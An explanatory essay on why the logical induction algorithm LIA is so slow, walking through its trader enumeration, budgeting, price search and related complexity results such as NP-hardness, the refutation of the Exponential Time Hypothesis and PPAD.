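# How much more computation a logical inductor needs than the traders it defeats

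## What a logical inductor must achieve, and what its cost is measured against

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time so that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced this definition and an algorithm that satisfies it, called LIA. LIA runs a growing list of fast betting strategies and chooses its probabilities to counter all of them at once, so it is far slower than any one of them. How much slower, and whether another algorithm could avoid the slowdown, depends on exactly what the definition requires.

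### Probabilities for settled questions

Someone who knows how to compute π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, so they could find it by computation alone, without learning anything more about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, as distinct from empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how an unseen coin toss landed. A computer can easily find the 87,653rd digit, but the digit at position 10^1,000,000 is too far out to compute, and a sensible person who has to bet on it will give a 7 about a 10% chance.

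Ordinary probability theory rules out an answer of 10%. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the remote digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1+1=2". Anyone certain that 1+1=2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is something else, the probability that it is a 7 must be zero under the same laws. The probability cannot be 10% in either case, because the laws describe a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, without needing any computation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the law until somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open what probability to assign in the meantime.

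Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A dealer who will both buy and sell that share at 10 cents is acting as though the sentence had a 10% chance of being true. Even before anyone knows the truth, we can test the dealer's prices by asking whether a bettor can make steady money from them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used a test of this kind to defend the laws of probability. They argued that beliefs that break the laws expose their holder to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. That test is too harsh for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can win for certain just by knowing a theorem the reasoner has not yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but restrict the bookmaker to strategies that a program can write down quickly.

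### The market and its traders

"Logical Induction" defines a market as a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, interpreted as the sentence's probability. The day is only the index n. The paper describes a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, in which the reasoner fills in column n on day n, however long that takes.

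A logical inductor learns what has been proved from a deductive process, a computable procedure that extends a finite list of proved sentences each day. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

Some bets take a very long time to settle and others never do, so the theory uses plausible worlds to value them in the meantime. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything the deductive process has published so far true. This standard is deliberately low, so a world in which the remote digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the deductive process publishes something that excludes it, because recognizing the conflict requires arithmetic. The rule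 for "not" is enough to exclude, from the start, any world in which "the digit is a 7" and its negation are both true.

A trading strategy for day n is a formula that says how many shares of each sentence to buy at given prices, with negative numbers for sales. The formula may combine the prices of day n and all earlier days by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. Every trade takes place at the listed price. If a strategy buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, the trader pays a net $2.47.

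A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. An efficient trader is a program that, given n, writes down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. The constant and the power can be arbitrarily large, but they must be the same every day. A program that takes n³ steps needs a thousand on day 10 and a million on day 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand on day 10 but more than 10³⁰ on day 100, and it eventually exceeds any polynomial limit. Computer scientists usually measure running time against the number of digits in the input, which would be seven for day 1,000,000. Here the limit depends on n itself, so on that day it is a constant times a fixed power of a million.

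This limit applies to writing the formula. The program receives only the number n, not the prices. Whoever runs the market later evaluates the formula on the prices, and that evaluation does not count towards the trader's time. The program must work out any other information it uses, such as which theorems the deductive process has already published, from n within the same limit.

### Exploitation and the criterion

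A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for each such share it has sold. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. The lower bound must hold in every plausible world, but there is no upper bound as long as some plausible worlds give higher and higher values.

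If the prices of a sentence A and its negation sum to 0.9 every day, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents a day. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so each pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents a day in all of them. After a thousand days it is up $100. Its net worth never drops below zero and rises without limit, so it exploits the market. The deductive process doesn't have to decide A, and the trader doesn't need to estimate whether A is true. The trader could even use a new sentence every day, as long as it can write the sentences down quickly.

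Other traders risk losses before they profit. Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence, say on day t, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost the 50 cents it spent each day. From day t on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. Its losses never exceed a fixed limit of about t/2 dollars, while its gains grow without limit, so this trader exploits the market too.

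The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable market that meets this criterion relative to a given deductive process. Levine (2026) still states essentially the same condition in the survey *Math for AI Safety*, and suggests using the market's prices to measure how confident one program should be about another's behaviour before a proof is available.

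A market can make mistakes for any finite stretch of time and still meet the criterion. It may let the prices of A and not-A sum to 0.9 on a million days, losing $100,000 to a trader, and still be a logical inductor if the mistake eventually stops. But it cannot make the same detectable mistake forever. For example, a slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write for each n, but the deductive process can confirm it only by running the computation. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 95 cents, an efficient trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for confirmation. So in any logical inductor that price must approach $1, however late the confirmation comes. By a similar argument, if no efficient trader can pick out the sevens in a sequence of very remote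 digits of π, the prices of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

The definition requires the formulas to be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the order. The rule "buy a pair when the prices sum to 0.9 or less, otherwise buy nothing" breaks this requirement because the order jumps from one pair to none at 0.9. The trader can avoid the jump by buying a full pair when the sum is 0.9 or less, nothing when it is 0.95 or more, and an amount that falls steadily from one pair to none in between. At 0.92, for example, it buys six tenths of a pair and gains just under 5 cents. It still never loses, and it still earns at least 10 cents every time the sum is 0.9 or less.

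Without continuity, there might be no price at which the market avoids losing to a trader, because prices and orders depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the self-referential sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". It is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so a trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would make money at every price. A continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero at some price between them, where the trader does nothing. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences, one sentence for each day, converge to 50 cents.

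### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A reasoner's overhead against a competitor is the reasoner's computing time on day n divided by the competitor's computing time on that day. If a trader used a million steps on day 100 and the market needed 10³⁰ steps to set that day's prices, the market's overhead against that trader would be 10²⁴. People who call logical induction slow may mean that this overhead is large, or they may mean something else.

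The plainest meaning of cost is the time it takes to compute one day's prices. The criterion puts no limit on this time, since a market only has to be computable. But the claim that logical inductors "outpace" deduction rests on theorems that measure time in days. If the price on day n is near 1 for a sentence that the deductive process will confirm on day 2ⁿ, the market is far ahead in days. It is ahead in running time only if computing the prices for day n takes less time than finding the proof. Any particular market has some fixed running time for day n, so the prediction comes first if proof lengths grow fast enough to exceed it. If they grow more slowly, a slow market may well publish its forecast after a plain proof search would have finished.

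Besides the computation done each day, a logical inductor needs some number of days before its prices become accurate. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that from some day N onwards, the price of the nth sentence on day n stays close to the right value. They put no limit on N. They also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay above, for example, 99 cents. If a function did this for every such threshold, one could decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is lower than the function allows. The second search always succeeds for an unprovable sentence, because a logical inductor's price for such a sentence settles below $1. One of the searches would therefore always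 finish, but no such decision procedure exists for a theory that can describe computer programs. A faster computer would not make the function computable. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some tradeoff between computation per day and the number of days needed, with markets that spend longer on each day needing fewer days, but they leave its size as an open problem.

The time allowed to the traders is a choice made in the definition. Each efficient trader has its own polynomial time bound, and no single polynomial covers them all, so the traders have no one running time that a market could aim to match. The definition could also use a different class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say that limiting traders to roughly n² steps would give "dumber" inductors with better running times, and that the method works equally well with linear-time traders, though some of the theorems would be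 lost. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls polynomial time "not crucial to the definition".

The 2016 paper lists seventeen things one might want from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and says that LIA fails to meet one of them, which is to "run efficiently, and be usable in practice". It concedes "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and states that "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use." MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, calls the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical". The authors ask for LIA to be compared with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal method for predicting observations. Its basic recipe of weighing many experts by their record and simplicity recurs in practical machine learning. The authors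 hoped LIA would also lead to practical methods, perhaps with a narrow subject, a collection of very fast traders and approximate prices found by standard optimisation, but they left that experiment to others.

"Logical Induction" does not work out how slow LIA is. It calls the algorithm's running time "underspecified", because the running time depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the candidate prices.

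## Listing, running and budgeting every efficient trader

Each day, LIA merges all the efficient traders into a single combined trader, designed so that if any of them could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, which prevents every efficient trader from exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues build the combined trader with two subroutines. TradingFirm lists the traders, runs them and adds up their orders, while Budgeter limits how much each one can lose. These steps make LIA exponentially slow even before the price search begins, though running the traders accounts for little of that computation.

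### Putting a clock on every program

No program can inspect every other program and decide whether it always finishes in polynomial time, so the efficient traders can't be listed by testing programs this way. Take any program M, and write a second program that, on input n, runs M for n steps. If M is still running after those steps, the second program stops. If M has halted, the second program counts to 2ⁿ before stopping. The second program therefore runs in polynomial time if M never halts, and in exponential time if M does. A program that could tell the two cases apart would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

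LIA lists pairs, each made up of a program and a polynomial, such as n² or 50n³, that limits the program's running time. On day n, LIA runs the program on input n and stops it after the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time and outputs a valid trading strategy for day n, LIA uses that strategy. Otherwise, the pair makes no trades that day.

Every entry is an efficient trader, because its clock limits it to polynomial running time. Every efficient trader is also on the list, because some polynomial bounds its running time and the list pairs its program with that polynomial. LIA doesn't have to work out which clock is right, because the same program appears with many clocks. For example, a program that takes 50n³ steps appears with the clock n², which is always too short, so that entry never trades. It also appears with the clock n⁴, which is long enough from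 day 50 on, and with the clock 50n³, which is exactly long enough every day. Most entries are useless, such as programs that loop forever or print something other than a trading strategy, but they do no harm beyond the computing time they waste.

### Letting traders in one at a time

The list is infinite, so LIA adds the traders gradually. Trader k does nothing before day k, so LIA runs n traders on day n. A trader that would exploit the market can still do so after a late start, because the trades it misses on its first k−1 days have a limited total value. If its net worth would have been bounded below and unbounded above with those trades, the same is true without them.

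On day n, running the first n traders takes up to as many steps as the sum of their clocks. Suppose the first three traders have clocks n², n³ and n⁵. On day 10 they take up to 100 + 1,000 + 100,000 = 101,100 steps, and the third trader accounts for almost 99% of that total. Seven more traders run on day 10, and their clocks may be much longer.

No single polynomial bounds this sum on every day. For example, 1,000n⁵ fails because the list includes a program that never halts, paired with the clock n⁶. Once this entry joins, it runs for all n⁶ steps on each day n, and n⁶ is larger than 1,000n⁵ from day 1,001 onwards. The same argument rules out every other polynomial, because the list always contains a clock of higher degree.

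The order of the list determines how far the sum rises above polynomial. If the kth trader may take nᵏ steps on day n and joins on day k, the newest trader on day n may take nⁿ steps, which grows faster than exponentially. But Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the list be computable and include every efficient trader at least once. LIA's builder can therefore pad the list with traders that do nothing, so that the others join later.

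| The kth real trader joins on day | Real traders running on day 1,000,000 | Longest clock on that day |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1,000,000 | 10^6,000,000 steps |
| 2^k | 19 | 10^114 steps |
| 2^(2^k) | 4 | 10^24 steps |

With enough padding, running the traders on day n takes about n^h(n) time, where h(n) can grow as slowly as the builder likes. But h(n) must grow without limit, or some traders would never join, so the total time grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

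The drawback is that traders can join very late. Under the slowest schedule in the table, the tenth trader joins on day 2^1,024. Even without padding, waits can be very long, because if the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program may come after about 2^100 shorter ones. The logical induction criterion allows any finite wait, but a builder who cares about particular traders can put them at the front.

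### Stopping a trader before it overspends

LIA cannot just add up the traders' orders. Suppose the prices of A and not-A sum to 90 cents every day. One trader buys ten pairs a day and gains $1 a day in every plausible world. Another sells ten thousand pairs a day and loses $1,000 a day. Together they sell 9,990 pairs and lose $999 a day. A market that only had to stop their combined order from making money could leave the sum at 90 cents forever, and the first trader would exploit it.

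Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Before each day's trading, it checks whether the trader's net worth on any earlier day was −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time. If so, the trader trades nothing from then on. If not, Budgeter compares the money the trader has left, which is b plus its net worth so far, with what today's order would lose in each world that is plausible today. If the loss is larger than the money left in any of these worlds, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the trader can afford it in all of them.

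Write T for today's order, V(W) for the trader's net worth in world W before today, and L(W) for what the order would lose in W, with a gain counted as a negative loss. For a trader that is still in, the order after budgeting is

T × the minimum, over all worlds W plausible today, of 1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + V(W))).

Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and only two worlds matter. Its net worth is −$7 in the first world and −$2 in the second, so it can lose another $3 in the first and $8 in the second. Today's order would lose $5 in the first world and $10 in the second, so the trader can afford three fifths of the order in the first and four fifths in the second. Budgeter applies the smaller fraction, and the trader places 60% of its order. Its net worth is then −$10 in the first world and −$8 in the second.

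That is the trader's last trade, because the check on earlier days uses its original orders, before any shrinking, and those orders would have brought its net worth to −$12. It stays out even if the deductive process rules out both worlds the next morning.

A budget can remove a trader that was right. Suppose the trader that buys "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents has to wait until day 30 for the deductive process to publish the sentence. On day 29 its net worth is −$14.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. With a budget of $10 it is removed after day 20, but with a budget of $15 it never reaches the limit and goes on to exploit the market. LIA therefore runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so at least one of its copies has a large enough budget to keep trading.

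### Going through every world

There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but only the truth values of the sentences the trader has traded so far matter. If there are m of these sentences, there are at most 2^m ways to mark them true or false. Budgeter goes through these assignments, throws out the implausible ones, and writes a term in its formula for each of the rest.

A trader might buy one share of A and one of not-A each day, using a new sentence for A every time. By day 20 it has traded 40 sentences, and there are 2^40, or about a trillion, ways to mark them true or false. A and not-A must have opposite values, so if the deductive process has settled none of the sentences, 2^20 of these assignments are plausible worlds and Budgeter's formula has about a million terms. By day 100 Budgeter has about 10^60 assignments to check and 10^30 terms to write. It does all this even though the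 trader's own program does almost no computation each day and buying a pair for less than $1 can't lose money in any plausible world.

Budgeter has to write a formula because today's loss depends on today's prices, which LIA sets only after it has the combined order. The formula uses only the operations allowed in a trading strategy. Its divisor, max(1, …), is never below 1, and the smallest of several numbers can be written as minus the largest of their negatives. The shrunken order is therefore continuous in the prices, as the price search requires. But the formula repeats the calculation of today's loss for every plausible world, and LIA has to recompute every term for each list of prices it tries.

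Throwing out implausible assignments adds another exponential search. To test one assignment, LIA tries every way of marking true or false the basic sentences (those not built from others with "and", "or" and "not") that occur in the deductive process's list. It keeps the assignment if some marking agrees with it and makes the whole list true.

The deductive process's list of theorems can grow exponentially. In the standard example, which limits each proof to n characters, the list includes a trivial equation such as "1+1=1+1" for every short enough expression, and the number of these expressions grows exponentially with n. Trying every combination of truth values for that many sentences takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The definition also allows a deductive process that publishes one short theorem a day, which would keep the list small, but the market would receive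 each theorem later.

### Searching for one bad world

The cut-off rule applies if the trader's net worth was −b or lower in any plausible world. One such world is enough, so checking the rule may not require a full list of plausible worlds. But finding that world can be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true.

Suppose a formula F is built from basic sentences about which the deductive process has published nothing, and a trader sells two shares of F at 50 cents each. The trader receives $1 and owes $2 if F is true, so its net worth is −$1 in every plausible world where F is true and +$1 in the others. It therefore exhausts a budget of $1 exactly when some assignment of truth values to the basic sentences makes F true. A Budgeter that always answered in time polynomial in the size of the trades would decide satisfiability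 in polynomial time.

Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most computer scientists expect that none exists.

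NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many traders are easy to check. If a trader holds shares only in sentences that have no logical connection to one another, its worst world is the one where everything it bought is worthless and everything it sold pays out. Applying this rule to every trader would take almost no time, but it gives the wrong answer for the trader that buys pairs at 90 cents. The rule counts both shares in a pair as possibly worthless, so the trader appears to have lost more than $10 after twelve days and eventually exhausts any budget, although it has never lost money. LIA would remove this trader from the combined trader and could then leave the prices of A and not-A summing to 90 cents forever. Budgeter therefore has to take some account of logic if LIA is to defeat traders that profit from logical connections between sentences.

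### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, most researchers assumed that finding a satisfying assignment for a Boolean formula takes exponential time in the worst case. They usually stated this assumption for 3-SAT, where the formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables or their negations to be true. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case, where v is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

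The hypothesis allows for algorithms faster than trying all 2^v assignments. The entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, in an online collection of open problems, put the record in August 2026 at about 1.307^v steps, using a randomized algorithm. With 100 variables that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, against about 10^30 for trying every assignment. Finding one bad world therefore already took far fewer steps than listing all of them, but the number of steps still grew exponentially with the number of variables.

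The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of the number of variables, v. The algorithm uses no randomness and also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, and a computer can check a version of the proof. OpenAI independently found a similar algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as 2 to the power of a constant times v × log log v / √(log v), apart from a polynomial factor.

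The fraction that multiplies v in that exponent shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, it is one half when there are 2^256 variables and one sixteenth when there are 2^65,536. Szeider worked through the algorithm's settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) and found that it does plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer's memory could hold an input that large. Fortnow predicts in a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will beat the method behind today's practical satisfiability solvers.

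For LIA, the refutation removes a reason to think that the search for one bad world must take exponential time. How much the new algorithm helps depends on the trader, because Budgeter would have to express "net worth is −b or lower" as a 3-SAT formula. Net worth is a sum of shares and cash, and writing a sum in this form takes extra variables for the digits of the running total. A trader that holds small, round numbers of shares adds few extra variables, but one whose holdings run to many digits may add so many that the new algorithm is no faster than the old ones. Fortnow says this happens when Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, is translated into 3-SAT.

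Even a proof that P = NP would not make LIA as written any faster. Its formula needs a term for every plausible world, because any of them might be the worst one at the prices LIA eventually chooses, so the formula would still be exponentially long. An algorithm that finds a single world, or counts the worlds without listing them, doesn't supply those terms.

Someone could redesign LIA so that it doesn't write the formula out. For each list of prices it tried, the new version would search for the world in which the trader can afford the smallest fraction of its order, then shrink the order to that fraction. This would give the same answer as the formula at every list of prices. Each search would be a problem in NP, so faster satisfiability algorithms would then help, and if P = NP, the searches would take polynomial time.

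Nothing in the recent results suggests that P = NP. Fortnow listed the question among those AI had not solved as of 4 November 2026, and new evidence later that month favored P ≠ NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers have seen proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

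### Adding the traders together

Once every trader has a budget, LIA can safely add up the orders. TradingFirm multiplies the order of trader k with budget b by the weight 2^(−k−b) and sums over all k and b. For example, the order of trader 3 with a budget of $2 is multiplied by 1/32. The weights add up to 1.

The weights have to fall as the budgets rise, so that the combined trader's possible losses stay bounded. A copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b, so it costs the combined trader at most b × 2^(−k−b). These limits add up to exactly $2 over all traders and budgets, so the combined trader can never be down by more than $2 in any plausible world. If one copy exploits the market, the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of its growing profit and loses no more than $2 on the others, so it exploits the market as well. If LIA can find prices that the combined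 trader cannot exploit, no efficient trader can exploit them either.

As written, the sum has infinitely many terms, one for every trader and budget. On day n only the first n traders have joined, so the others drop out. Because every price lies between 0 and 1, LIA can calculate from a trader's formulas the most it could have bought or sold, whatever the prices. It then calculates a whole number C that is larger than anything one of the n traders could have lost so far. A budget above C makes no difference, so all the copies of trader k with such budgets place the same order. Their weights add up to 2^(−k−C), and LIA replaces them with a single term. That leaves n × C budgeted orders and n unbudgeted ones. If C is 50 on day 10, the sum has 510 terms.

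C can be enormous because a large number takes little time to write. A trader needs only 31 digits to order 10^30 shares. Once one trader does so, C is above 10^30. LIA uses the same C for every trader, so it writes out more than 10^30 budgeted copies of each one on the list, including those that trade one share a day.

This extra computation, unlike the list of worlds, is easy to remove. Budgets of $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on would work just as well, because every limit on a trader's losses is below some power of two. With a weight of 4^(−j) for the budget of 2^j dollars, the combined trader's possible loss would still be at most $2. An order for 10^30 shares would then require about a hundred copies of each trader.

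## Finding prices that no combination of traders can beat

After TradingFirm writes the combined trader's formula, a third subroutine, MarketMaker, searches for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing, however the sentences turn out. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. It counts every way of marking the sentences true or false as a world, even one in which A and not-A are both true. Logic affects the prices only through the traders' orders. If A and not-A together cost 90 cents, traders programmed with the rule for "not" buy both, and their purchases push the prices up.

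### Prices that stay put

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist by using a rule for adjusting prices. Start with any list of prices for the sentences in today's order. To each price, add the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell. Then cut the result to lie between 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + net shares bought)).

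The rule adds shares to dollars, which is odd, but only the direction of the change matters. The price rises if the trader is buying and falls if it is selling. A fixed point is a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged.

With one sentence, a graph of the new price against the old one shows why a fixed point exists. The rule can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal, where the two prices are equal, and ends on or below it. The order is continuous in the price, so the curve has no breaks and must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem of 1912 extends this to any number of dimensions. It states that every continuous rule that sends each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it is. The possible price lists for five sentences form a five-dimensional cube, so the theorem applies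 to them.

At a fixed point, the combined trader buys shares of a sentence only if the price is already $1, because otherwise the purchase would raise the price. A share never pays more than $1, so the purchase can't make a profit. The trader sells shares of a sentence only if the price is $0, so it receives nothing and may owe $1 a share. It doesn't trade any other sentence, so it can't make a profit in any world.

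Suppose only two traders place orders for a sentence with price p. The first buys 0.7 − p shares and has weight 1/4, and the second buys 0.4 − p shares and has weight 1/8. The combined order is (0.7 − p)/4 + (0.4 − p)/8, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.025 shares after weighting and the second sells 0.025, so the market takes no position. The price is half as far from 0.7 as from 0.4 because the first trader has twice the weight.

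There can be many fixed points. If one trader buys pairs of A and not-A when their prices sum to less than 95 cents, and another sells pairs when the sum is more than $1.05, then every price list with a sum between those limits is a fixed point, whatever the price of A alone. MarketMaker takes the first acceptable list it finds, and other traders have to narrow the range.

### Searching for the prices

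An exact fixed point may be irrational. For example, if a trader buys ½ − p² shares at price p, the fixed point is p = 1/√2. MarketMaker therefore accepts any list of rational prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. These limits add up to at most $1 over all days, so the combined trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

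The gain changes continuously with the prices, so every list close enough to a fixed point is acceptable, and some of those lists consist of fractions. MarketMaker tries all lists of fractions one by one until it finds an acceptable one. The search always ends, but the proof gives no limit on how long it takes.

The order of the list affects the number of tries even with one sentence. In the example with the price of 0.60, suppose MarketMaker tries simple fractions first, in the order 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on. On day 5 the allowance is about 3.1 cents. The combined trader can gain at most 1.9 cents at a price of 1/2, so MarketMaker accepts that price. From day 6 the allowance is too small for 1/2, and MarketMaker continues to 3/5, the tenth fraction it tries. If it instead worked upwards from zero in steps of 1/1024, it would need about 600 tries on day 10.

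With five sentences and a spacing of 2^(−10), there are about 2^10 possible prices for each sentence and 2^50, or about 10^15, price lists. The five sentences have 32 worlds, so checking every list in every world takes about 3.6 × 10^16 evaluations. At a billion evaluations a second, this would take a computer more than a year. Each further sentence multiplies the number of lists by about a thousand.

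MarketMaker can find the trader's largest possible gain without checking all 32 worlds. Because MarketMaker ignores logic, the trader's best world is always the one where every sentence the trader buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. Five additions give the gain in that world. Budgeter can't use this shortcut, and MarketMaker still has 10^15 lists of prices to try even with it.

A spacing of 2^(−10) may also be far too coarse. A trader can order 10^30 × (0.7 − p) shares, which changes from a huge purchase to a huge sale as the price p rises past 70 cents. Budgeter limits the size of this order but not how suddenly it changes. To keep the gain within the allowance, MarketMaker may have to set the price correctly to more than 30 decimal places.

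The allowance of 2^(−n) is stricter than the proof requires, since any allowances with a finite sum would work. With 1/n² dollars on day n, for example, the combined trader could never be more than $1.65 ahead. The allowance on day 100 would be a hundredth of a cent instead of about 10^(−30) dollars. The grid could then be much coarser, but the number of lists would still grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

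### Would a cleverer search help?

For a single sentence, MarketMaker can find the price much faster by bisection. If the trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, MarketMaker can try the price halfway between them and keep the half of the range in which the trader switches from buying to selling. Repeating this about a hundred times fixes the price to 30 decimal places. This doesn't work with two sentences, because the right price for one depends on the price of the other.

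Another approach is to apply the adjustment rule repeatedly. This works well in the one-sentence example. Starting from zero, the price rises to 22.5 cents, then 36.6, then 45.4, and after ten rounds it is within a cent of 60.

The same method fails for a simple order on two sentences. Let p be the price of A and q the price of B, and suppose the trader buys q − ½ shares of A and ½ − p shares of B. The only fixed point is 50 cents for both. Starting from 60 cents for A and 50 for B, the prices go to 60 and 40, then 50 and 30, then 30 and 30, and continue to spiral outwards. After six rounds they reach the edge of the square of possible prices, and then they cycle through the same eight pairs of prices. Smaller adjustments would slow the spiral but not reverse it.

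This example is equivalent to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads, the trader's orders are proportional to how much each player would gain by showing heads rather than tails.

The same translation works for any number of players with two actions each. Each player has one sentence, whose price is the probability that the player takes action 1. The number of shares the trader buys is the player's expected gain from choosing action 1 over action 2. At a fixed point, the price is $1 if action 1 is better and $0 if it is worse, and it can lie in between only if the two are equally good. These are exactly the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. A fast MarketMaker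 that worked for every formula would therefore also find Nash equilibria fast.

### PPAD

Nash equilibria and Brouwer fixed points always exist, so the difficulty lies in finding them. In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of such problems, called PPAD. Its standard problem is set in a network with exponentially many points, each with at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. A short program computes the arrows at any given point. Given one point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the network is finite and the path can't revisit a point. But following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps.

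Price searches have the same form. We can divide the cube of price lists into tiny cells and define a path from cell to cell that ends in one containing an approximate fixed point. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points or Nash equilibria is provably as hard as finding the end of such a path, so a polynomial-time method for either problem would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, since a proposed solution to a PPAD problem is quick to check.

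Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, recall a limit that doesn't depend on unproved beliefs. An algorithm that can only try points and see where a rule sends them needs exponentially many tries in the number of dimensions, even with random choices and a fixed level of accuracy. MarketMaker's search is of this kind, since it only evaluates the formula at one price list at a time. A faster search would have to use the formula's structure, and PPAD-hardness is evidence that using that structure doesn't help in general.

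Accepting less accurate prices may not help either. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns networks of simple arithmetic gates that may contain loops, where the task is to give each gate an output that fits its inputs. In 2016 Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured that this task stays PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may be wrong and the others need only be roughly right. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture in its original form, but the paper still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

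A trader can turn such a network into orders by assigning a sentence to each gate, buying that sentence when its price is below the gate's correct output, and selling it when the price is above. If the conjecture is true, a MarketMaker for arbitrary formulas would have to solve a PPAD-hard problem even if it were allowed to lose a small fixed amount per sentence, instead of 2^(−n) dollars in total.

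### Hard forecasts

A related result concerns forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. No forecaster who announces a definite number can guarantee calibration if the weather reacts to the forecast, because it might rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

Grouping nearby forecasts removes this difficulty. Against such weather, a forecaster can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. It then rains every other day, which fits forecasts of about 50%. Foster and Hart's *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018) constructs a forecaster that achieves this smooth calibration against any weather without using randomness. Weak calibration, a closely related notion, divides each forecast among neighboring points of a grid, with shares that change continuously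 with the forecast. As in LIA, this continuity allows a fixed-point argument.
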